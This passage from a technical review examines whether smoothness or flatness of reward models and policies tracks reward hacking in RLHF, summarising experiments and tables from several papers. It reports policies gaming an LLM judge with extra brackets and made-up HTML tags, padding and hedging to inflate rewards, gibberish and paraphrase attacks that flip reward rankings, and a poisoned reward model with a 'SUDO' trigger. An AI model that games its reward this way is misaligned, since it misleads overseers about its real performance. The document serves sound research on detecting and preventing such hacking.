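Lower sharpness didn't predict which method would do better either. On the ant task without IGNITE, the surrogate's sharpness was 0.18 at REINFORCE's designs and 1.88 at gradient ascent's, but REINFORCE's best design scored slightly lower, at 0.255 compared with 0.303. This is only weak evidence, because the two methods search in different ways.

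A direct test would be fairly easy on the tasks with simulators. Researchers could train a few hundred surrogates that fit the data equally well, measure each one's sharpness, run the same search against all of them, and compare the final designs' predicted scores with their true scores. If the sharper surrogates overestimated more, sharpness would be a useful warning sign even for engineers who don't penalize it.

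## Does flatness track reward hacking in language model training?

Within a single training run, flatness and reward hacking seem to change together. But in language model training, researchers have measured the flatness of the policy's weights, not of the reward model. Nobody seems to have run the more direct experiment of smoothing a language reward model and testing how well it holds up under optimization.

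### Flatness and accuracy within one run

Ackermann and colleagues began with a proxy and gold experiment on TL;DR, a standard task of summarizing Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized policies with 0.5 to 2.8 billion parameters against the proxies.

They used a KL penalty with reference resets, an existing technique for long training runs. Every 200 steps, they replaced the penalty's reference policy with the current policy, which reset the penalty to zero and allowed the policy to move away again.

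In one run with a 1-billion-parameter policy, they tracked the proxy reward, the norm of the policy gradient, the policy's sharpness (the largest drop in reward among 32 random perturbations) and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. They computed the loss on pairs of summaries from the current policy, labelled by the gold model. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and loss fell together.

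The theory predicts this, but one run is weak evidence. Any two quantities that rise and fall with every reset will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The paper also gives no correlation coefficient, only curves averaged over 30 steps.

A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the flatness on purpose. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a penalty on the gradient norm, which they call gradient regularization, and varied the penalty's strength. Stronger penalties gave a lower Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own summaries. A strong penalty could even reduce the loss below its starting value, which they never saw with a KL penalty or resets.

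However, the loss also depends on how much the policy's summaries vary in quality. A reward model can rank an excellent summary above a terrible one more easily than it can rank two decent ones, so the loss can fall without the scores for good summaries becoming more reliable.

### Are resets just a weaker KL penalty?

The researchers compared resets against an ordinary KL penalty on two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The table gives the percentage of the policy's summaries that the gold model ranked above a reference summary.

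| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped a lot in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth.

One objection is that resets merely weaken the penalty. In each round with KL coefficient $\tau$, the ideal policy multiplies each response's weight by $e^{r/\tau}$. After $k$ rounds the total factor is $e^{kr/\tau}$, the same as in a single round with a coefficient of $\tau/k$. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one long round at 0.06.

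Ackermann and colleagues ran both versions. After 1,200 steps the two policies had roughly the same proxy reward, but the one trained with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Lower fixed coefficients did not match resets. Shrinking the coefficient over time helped, but it did not match resets either. So more of the proxy reward came from the reward model's errors in the policy trained without resets.

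The researchers attribute the difference to flatness. But they explain why the shrinking coefficient failed by saying that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. That explanation would work just as well if flatness played no role.

They also tried resets with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rates changed by less than two points in either direction. They speculate that the resets had little effect because, without a reward model, there were no sharp peaks to avoid. The result fits their theory, though the two training methods differ in many other ways.

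### Penalizing the gradient norm directly

Resets need many training steps and control the gradient norm only indirectly, so the researchers next used gradient regularization in place of the KL penalty. They tested it on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. These are the percentages of Qwen policies' answers that it preferred to reference answers:

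| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularization did best at every size. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, which protects every method from the worst overoptimization. The table therefore mostly compares how good each policy became before overoptimization made it worse.

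For the 1.5B model, they repeated the whole process twice more, with new starting policies and new reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty both times, 28.3% to 25.1% and 40.2% to 38.5%. But in the repeat with the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4%. Across all three runs, gradient regularization led the KL penalty by about 2 points on average, while the KL penalty's results varied by 13 points between runs.

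The method looks less impressive on summarization. Its best win rate in design tests on Pythia 1B was 58.4%, while the earlier table gives 62.2% for a KL penalty and 78.1% for resets with the same model and task. The paper doesn't compare these figures directly, the training settings may differ, and the design tests used one run each. Still, the researchers showed on this same task that the gradient norm tracks the reward model's accuracy, so one would expect penalizing it to work well there.

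The same tests leave it unclear why the method works. To save time, it perturbs only part of the network and reuses responses from the unperturbed policy. Perturbing all the weights lowered the best win rate to 53.6%, and sampling new responses from the perturbed policy lowered it to 53.0%. If the method worked only by finding flat regions, these changes should presumably have helped, because they measure flatness more faithfully. The researchers suggest that they hurt because perturbing the embeddings destabilizes training and new samples add noise.

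### Hacking a language model judge

The most striking results come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters provided the reward. It was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and it scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with a reward from a simple rule that checks the final answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each policy solved.

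| Reward and policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to inflate its scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. In the run with the 0.5B policy, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. By the end of its run, the larger policy solved almost no problems.

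Replacing the rule with the judge lowered the unregularized policies' scores by 31 and 71 points. Gradient regularization recovered about two thirds of the first loss and over nine tenths of the second. The conference listed the paper as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the paper's own title uses "Mitigates", which fits these results better because part of each loss remained.

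A regularized policy trained on the 1.5B judge did as well as an unregularized policy trained on a 4B judge. The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable here than on AlpacaFarm, because the researchers reused settings from their earlier experiments instead of tuning either method for mathematics. A better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

Gradient regularization also raised accuracy by 4.1 and 2.8 points when a rule checked the answers, although no response could make the rule accept a wrong answer. The researchers note that the reward included up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness, and that the unregularized policy concentrated on formatting. On MATH, a harder problem set, accuracy was 54.8% without regularization and 57.6% with it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularization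 and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it.

They describe both effects as kinds of reward hacking. That seems a stretch for MATH, where the unregularized policy simply learned less about hard questions. A simpler explanation is that seeking flat regions improves training in ways unrelated to errors in the reward. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) provide some support for this in *Flat-RLVR*. They applied sharpness-aware minimization to policies whose answers a program could check exactly. The policies became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. They attribute this gain to a more varied policy, not a more accurate reward. So a better policy from a flatness method doesn't show that the reward model's errors were sharp.

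### What the gradient norm detects

A policy with two possible responses shows why the gradient norm might rise when hacking begins. Suppose the policy uses a trick with probability $p$, and the trick earns 2 extra points, so it adds $2p$ to the expected reward. If the policy has one weight $\phi$ and $p = \sigma(\phi)$, as in the earlier example, the gradient is $2p(1-p)$. It is about 0.02 when $p$ is 1%, 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, and about 0.02 again when $p$ is 99%.

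The gradient norm is therefore high while the policy is switching to the trick and low once the switch is complete. It would follow the same path if the new behaviour were a real improvement worth 2 points. In the summarization run, for example, the gradient norm spiked after every reset, and resets gave that model its best results. A developer who treated each spike as a sign of hacking would have stopped a successful run.

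None of these experiments measured the smoothness of a reward model. The GSM8K runs all used the same fixed judge, yet the 1.5B policies trained on it ended at 1.9%, 55.5% and 67.8%. No measurement of the judge alone could have distinguished those three runs. One judge may be generally harder to exploit than another, but whether a particular policy will exploit a judge also depends on the training method.

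Flat but wrong maxima also had little chance to appear in these experiments. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that such maxima could make the gradient norm misleading to monitor, though they know of no proxy that has them. The best-known candidate is a reward that keeps rising gradually with response length. Their experiments with reward models capped responses at 106 tokens, so a policy could not have exploited such a reward for long. The models were also small; the largest policy in any of the experiments had 3 billion parameters.

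### Discounting fragile judgments

Ono and colleagues look at the reward model's weights instead of the policy's. Their method, described earlier, shrinks or reverses a response's advantage if a small change to the reward model's final layer would flip its sign. They compared it with ordinary GRPO, which used only a KL penalty, and with three other defences against overoptimization:

- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) trains three reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree.
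- Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO) keeps the policy close to responses that the original policy might have produced.
- AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to estimate its uncertainty, then optimizes a pessimistic version of the reward.

The table gives the percentage of final responses that beat a reference response, according to a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
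|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Ono and colleagues' method | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Their method came first in five of the six columns, but three of those leads were under 3 points and within or close to the variation between runs. On summarization with Qwen 1.5B, it scored 12 points below BSPO and did no better than ordinary GRPO.

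The new method's 39-point lead over GRPO in the first column comes mostly from its greater stability. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and then collapsed to 21.0%, while the new method peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. With a very small KL coefficient of 0.001, both methods collapsed. Retraining the reward model during the run, with more weight on comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses, brought GRPO to 57.6%, close to the new method's 60.0%.

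The baseline may also have been weak. Ackermann and colleagues got 62.2% from a KL penalty alone with the same model, task and gold reward model. They tried coefficients between 0.03 and 0.08, whereas Ono and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between. The setups differ in other ways, including that Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward model on more than twice as many comparisons. But a better coefficient might have closed much of the gap.

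Most of the gain also doesn't depend on how the final layer responds to each answer. In one variant, the researchers weighted responses only by the size of their advantages. This is equivalent to moving every advantage towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small ones change sign. If the amount is 1, an advantage of 3 becomes 2 and an advantage of 0.4 becomes −0.6. The variant scored 54.3% in the first column, which accounts for 33 of the 39 points gained. It is sensible to distrust small differences in score, but this doesn't require measuring the reward model's steepness.

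### When a more accurate reward gives a worse policy

The method's main setting is a quantile that determines the share of responses whose advantage is reversed. Ono and colleagues varied it for two Pythia 1B reward models. They trained one on 116,000 comparisons and the other on 2.3 million, and judged that the second had overfitted. During policy training, they measured how often the reward model agreed with the gold model about pairs of the policy's responses. All figures are percentages, and those for the second reward model come from single runs.

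| Quantile | Accuracy, 116,000 comparisons | Win rate, 116,000 comparisons | Accuracy, 2.3 million comparisons | Win rate, 2.3 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.9 | 21.0 | 59.8 | 64.1 |
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.3 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| 0.3 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 62.6 | 47.3 |
| 0.4 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 43.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.6 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 49.2 |

The method made both reward models more accurate on the policy's responses. With the first reward model, the policy usually improved as well. With the second, every quantile gave a worse policy than ordinary GRPO, and the quantile with the highest accuracy gave the lowest win rate. Qwen 1.5B showed a similar pattern with a reward model trained on the smaller dataset. Raising the quantile from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the reward model's accuracy from 67.1% to 71.7% but reduced the policy's win rate from 66.0% to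 53.6%.

A reward model can thus become more trustworthy, staying accurate on the policy's outputs, while the policy becomes less useful. This can happen if the policy learns little and keeps producing responses that the reward model ranks accurately. An evaluation therefore needs to consider both accuracy under optimization and how much the policy improved.

A developer would also struggle to choose the quantile. The best value in these experiments ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the model and the amount of data. The researchers chose it by the gold win rate, as they did with the settings of the other methods. That requires a gold reward model, and a developer who had one would train on it instead.

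The radius itself did identify unreliable judgments. The advantage of a response with a larger radius more often had the same sign under the gold model. It also kept its sign more often when the researchers added noise to the token embeddings, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The noise test is a rare measurement of a language reward model's sensitivity to its input. However, it compares responses scored by one reward model, so it doesn't show which of two reward models is more trustworthy.

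### Has anyone smoothed a language reward model and tested it?

Flatness does not appear to track reward hacking in language model training, but no published experiment seems to have applied spectral normalization, an input gradient penalty or sharpness-aware minimization to a language reward model and then measured overoptimization.

The closest result concerns images. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a learned reward. They measured sharpness as how far the reward fell under the worst small change to each generated image, and used two other reward models as stand-ins for human preference. During training, sharpness correlated with the two stand-ins at −0.80 and −0.67, so images tended to score lower on both when the reward around them was sharper. This measures the smoothness of the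 reward function itself. But like the summarization result, it comes from within a run, where sharpness and quality could both have been drifting over time.

They then trained generators on a flattened reward, using the worst score near each image and near the generator's current weights. Scores improved on all three reward models, including the one the generator was optimizing, where the score rose from 24.9 to 32.0 with one training method. So flattening stopped the generator from exploiting the reward and also made the reward easier to optimize, much as smoothness did in robot imitation. A study with 17 human judges supported the results, though the researchers consider it too small to be definitive.

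Image generators may also benefit more from smoothing than language models would. In these experiments, the generator follows the slope of the reward with respect to each pixel, so a misleading slope does immediate harm. In RLHF, the policy receives only scores for finished responses.

The closest work on language models uses adversarial training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find poor responses that a reward model overrated, then added them to the reward model's training data. They report more stable RLHF and less reward hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several adversarial training methods. A language model judge preferred policies trained with the resulting reward models to those trained with an ordinary one, and these policies drifted less from the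 reference model. The most heavily trained reward model had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one but still produced better policies. This suggests that robustness reflects something about a reward model's quality that held-out loss does not.

But a reward model can become more robust to attack without becoming smoother. If an attack makes a small edit that ruins a good answer, the model must become steeper there to score the edited answer correctly. The smaller drift could also come from a smaller spread of scores.

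Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, added a smoothness penalty to language reward models that applies to the scores at successive tokens of a single response. In an 8-billion-parameter model, combining it with a related penalty cut the mean squared change in score per token from 4.27 to 0.23. Accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 90%, and reinforcement learning produced policies of similar quality. Neither penalty limits the difference in score between two similar finished responses, which is what a policy exploits. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to smooth.

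The argument for smooth language reward models therefore rests on theory, on analogies with robots, engineering designs and images, and on experiments that flattened something other than the reward model. A language reward model with a lower Lipschitz constant might be harder to exploit than one with a higher constant, but nobody has tested this, so developers have no experimental grounds for expecting it.

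Technical difficulty explains only part of this gap. Imposing a tight Lipschitz bound on a pretrained transformer is hard, but sharpness-aware minimization needs no change to the network and only about doubles the compute needed to train the reward model. Researchers could test it with almost the same proxy and gold setups that both groups used. They would mainly need to match the reward models' held-out accuracy and check that any effect isn't just a change of scale, as discussed earlier.

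## Which reward model failures does smoothness miss?

Smoothness misses failures in which a reward model gradually overrates a broad class of responses, such as long or confident ones, because a large error can build up through many small changes in score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every extra word, even a useless one. A developer who tests single-word edits will see almost no change in the score, but a policy that adds 500 words gains 5 points, as much as it gained from the odd string of characters in the first section. Limiting the score change to half a point per edit would rule out the string but allow the padding.

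### Harmless edits that change the ranking

Reward models do make abrupt jumps, and a well-chosen smoothness test could catch many of them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the response pairs of a standard benchmark, RewardBench, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some edits use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as paraphrases and typos, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. The paper compared rankings rather than raw scores, because adding quotation marks, for example, could justifiably lower both scores in a pair.

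They tested ten leading models. The table shows how often two of them preferred the better response before and after some of the edits. The 8B model scores each response, while the 70B model is a language model that picks the better of two responses.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B | Skywork-Critic-Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
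| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after the lines of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The mathematics result is evidence of a flaw in the original benchmark, where correct solutions always put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. The models could therefore get part of their accuracy from the format alone. Of the seven models that give scores, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

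A drop in ranking accuracy doesn't measure steepness alone. If the better response leads by 0.2 points, an edit that moves the scores by 0.3 can reverse the ranking, but the same edit is harmless if the lead is 5 points. Wu and colleagues also found edits that changed the scores drastically without reducing accuracy much. The code comments are a different problem. Adding "# bad" to both programs had no effect, so the models apparently react to the praise and criticism in the comments, which is more like a consistent bias than fragility.

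### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

The same researchers trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. For a response that people had rated $s$, the loss was

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. This is a kind of smoothing, but it limits changes in score only between paraphrases. The model can still be steep where the meaning changes, so the penalty avoids the main problem with a single limit on the slope. The table compares accuracy before and after the edits.

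| Prompts | Ordinary training | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in every row, and by more than adding the paraphrases to the training data did. But it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs, and on safety the penalized model was less accurate even after the edits. Oddly, on the subtle chat prompts the penalty hardly reduced the loss from paraphrases (6.6 points to 6.4), although it nearly halved the loss from the other edits.

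The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the penalized model's choices in up to 59% of cases. A change in reward scale can't explain this, because best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. This result is probably the best evidence that some form of smoothing helps a language reward model. But best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the original policy, and the advantage might disappear under stronger optimization.

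### Searching for a paraphrase that reverses a judgment

Average results over fixed edits can hide much worse cases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks the pair correctly, but some edit that keeps the substance and people's preference the same would reverse its ranking. The researchers searched for such edits as follows:

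1. Compute the input gradient norm at every token of both responses.
2. Pick the five steepest positions in each response.
3. Have GPT-4o reword those positions without changing the meaning.
4. Repeat up to 15 times, or until the ranking reverses.

They also tried adding a warning to the better response ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and a recommendation to the worse one. These are the percentages of correctly ranked pairs that each method reversed:

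| Reward model | Paraphrase, harmlessness | Added phrases, harmlessness | Paraphrase, truthfulness | Added phrases, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 41.0 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen 4B | 37.8 | 33.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 99.4 |

These are worst-case figures, so ordinary paraphrases would reverse far fewer pairs. The warnings are also a slightly unfair test, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it calls itself misleading. The two Skywork models initially ranked only 28% of the truthfulness pairs correctly, and many of those correct rankings may have had narrow margins.

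Instability in this sense depends on the margins as well as on steepness, as ranking accuracy does. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100.

The researchers also tested a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed over 92% of its correct rankings. Smoothness is meant to exclude narrow spikes like this, but a developer who sampled ordinary edits would be very unlikely to try that word. Only a guarantee covering every possible input would rule out such a spike, and current guarantees for large transformers are far too loose to do so.

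### Length, confidence and formatting

Annotators choose longer answers disproportionately often, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data. In one of those studies, two methods of correcting for length weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

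*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems to separate the effect of length from that of correctness in five reward models. It compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of about the same length (roughly 180 words), and then with a padded version of a correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons, but none of the five did. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalized it, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong answer. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

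All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The way Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias suggests that it is a gentle slope rather than a set of spikes. They took the average difference between the model's final features for padded and concise answers, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $p$, and removed the part of every response's features that lies along $p$. This significantly reduced the bias without lowering accuracy. The reward is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the feature vector, so the part they removed is $(w\cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. Its slope with respect to the features is $|w \cdot p|$ everywhere, with no especially steep point for a test to find. (The features themselves could still jump when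 the text changes.)

Style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the RM-Bench benchmark uses a language model to rewrite detailed Markdown answers in two plainer styles. Each of its hard pairs contains a correct answer in a plainer style and an incorrect one in a richer style. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on these pairs. On chat prompts, seven of them scored the correct answer higher only 17% to 33% of the time, well below chance, and the eighth did so 55% of the time.

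Formatting can also cause abrupt jumps in reward, so smoothness can catch some formatting biases and miss others. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), 0.7% of the training pairs wrongly favoured a response in bold over an identical plain one, and 1.4% wrongly favoured a list. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. A developer who tested bold text as an edit would notice how often the model preferred it. But each instance might add only 0.1 points to the reward, so the slope would look harmless. A policy can exploit even a tiny preference if it holds consistently and satisfying it has no downside.

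### Poor answers that an attacker can find

Edits to ordinary responses also can't reveal overrated responses that look nothing like them. The attacking policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained, mentioned earlier, did find such responses. It earned reward when the target reward model scored its response above the initial policy's average and a second reward model scored it very low. Each of three leading models had a different weakness:

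- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt.
- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long answer.
- Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases. Swapping words for synonyms, an older kind of attack that stays close to an ordinary response, worked in only 13% to 20%.

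This gap suggests that the worst errors are some distance from ordinary responses, outside the range of a test that uses small edits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a good answer usually stays good when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so the older attack had little chance of producing a terrible one. The experiment also doesn't show how steep the reward is around the responses that the attacker found. In two of the three cases, the reward may even have been too flat. If a paragraph of nonsense hardly lowers the score of a long answer, a smoother reward would probably be no better at penalizing it.

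Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model can score meaningless text above good answers.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. They retrained the reward model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In an experiment with proxy and gold reward models, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that performance declined later and less. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

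Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take a similar approach but use the reward model itself to guide the search for responses it scores incorrectly. Training on these failures made the model more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, while its accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same. Neither method requires knowing whether an error is a narrow spike or part of a broad region.

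### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, present the hardest case for smoothness as a measure. They argue that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. Ordinary benchmarks hardly test for this, because they usually assume that one response is better. The researchers therefore propose two measures. If $u$ is a response's true quality and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in score that counts as a tie, they are

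$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \,\big|\, u(a) > u(b)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \,\big|\, u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is the chance that a reward model scores the better of two responses clearly higher. Specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good responses roughly equal scores.

In their example, the reward model Skywork V1 scored answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Over eight such answers, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83% and its specificity was 25%.

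A smoothness test might miss this. Djokovic and Farah are different people, so a semantic distance measure could put the two answers far apart, and an 18-point difference over a long distance isn't steep.

High accuracy doesn't prevent oversensitivity either. Suppose true quality comes in whole units and the reward model adds an error of up to half a unit in either direction, with every size of error equally likely. Better responses always score higher, so accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is perfect. But if scores within 0.1 units of each other count as ties, only 19% of equally good pairs tie. A policy can learn whatever feature separates the rest, such as a slightly more cautious tone.

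### Turning the scores into steps

The proposed remedy groups responses of similar quality and gives everything in a group the same reward. For each batch of responses to a prompt, the algorithm

1. scores each response four more times with 2% of the network's units dropped out, and uses the spread of these scores as an estimate of the model's uncertainty;
2. calculates the probability that each pair's true scores are within $\Delta$ points of each other, treating the errors as normally distributed;
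3. forms clusters in which every pair has a probability above a threshold $p^*$;
4. replaces each score by the rank of its cluster.

The researchers used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$ for Skywork V1. Suppose three responses score −1, −4 and −20, each with a standard deviation of 2. The first two are within 10 points of each other with probability 0.99, so they share a cluster. The second and third are within 10 points with probability 0.02, so the third goes in a separate cluster. The rewards become 2, 2 and 1.

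On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested, from 35–45% to 50–79%. Discriminative ability fell from 93–99% to 83–97%.

To test the effect on reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which 80% or 90% of the pairs favoured following instructions correctly. The rest favoured hedged answers over equally correct confident ones. Policies trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse. With the 80% mixture, they filled their answers with "possibly". Policies trained on the clustered rewards kept performing well and hedged much less. Clipping extreme scores worked well with the 90% mixture but very badly with the 80% one.

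They also compared raw and clustered rewards from the four existing reward models, using two KL coefficients and three tests of mathematics and instruction following. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none. But with only three runs per setting, even a large drop may not count as significant. In one comparison, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three clustered runs failed, but the scores varied so much between runs that the result counted as a tie.

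### Two smoothness measures, opposite verdicts

A clustered reward changes in steps. If the other responses in the batch stay fixed, a small change to a response usually leaves it in the same cluster, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. A developer who measured the input gradient norm at sampled responses would find the reward perfectly smooth. But two responses on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close in embedding space and still differ by a full point. The ratio of reward difference to distance therefore has no upper limit, which makes the Lipschitz constant infinite. The clustered reward gets the best possible result on gradient norm and the worst possible on the Lipschitz constant, even though policies hacked it less than the raw reward.

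For actual text the constant is finite, but it can still be far larger than for the raw scores. Measuring the average change from harmless edits, instead of the largest change, would fit the hacking results better, but only if the thresholds between steps fall in gaps between groups of equally good responses. Otherwise, the steps don't reduce the average change. Suppose harmless edits move the raw score by about 1 point, and the developer rounds every score to the nearest 10. About one edit in ten then crosses a threshold and changes the score by 10 points, so the average change is still 1.

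A limit on the slope does not stop a policy from accumulating reward through many small changes. If the raw reward adds 0.3 points for each "possibly", the slope is gentle, but the policy can keep raising its score by adding more. Under clustering, the reward is a staircase, and one more "possibly" usually leaves it unchanged, so training does little to start the habit. Some of the improvement may instead come from slower learning, since the policy learns nothing from a batch whose responses all share a cluster. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help to separate the two explanations.

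### Edits that should change the score

A reward model can also be so smooth that its score barely changes when a small edit changes the meaning. "Take one tablet every 12 hours" and "Take one tablet every 2 hours" differ by one character, but the second could be dangerous. A reward model that gives both a score of 3 looks ideal on any test that treats smaller score changes as better. The constant reward discussed earlier is the extreme case of this failure.

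Researchers who study image classifiers call this excessive invariance, a term from a 2018 paper by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that training a classifier to resist small changes can make the problem worse. They changed images by amounts the classifiers were built to ignore, until people saw a different class. The classifiers kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

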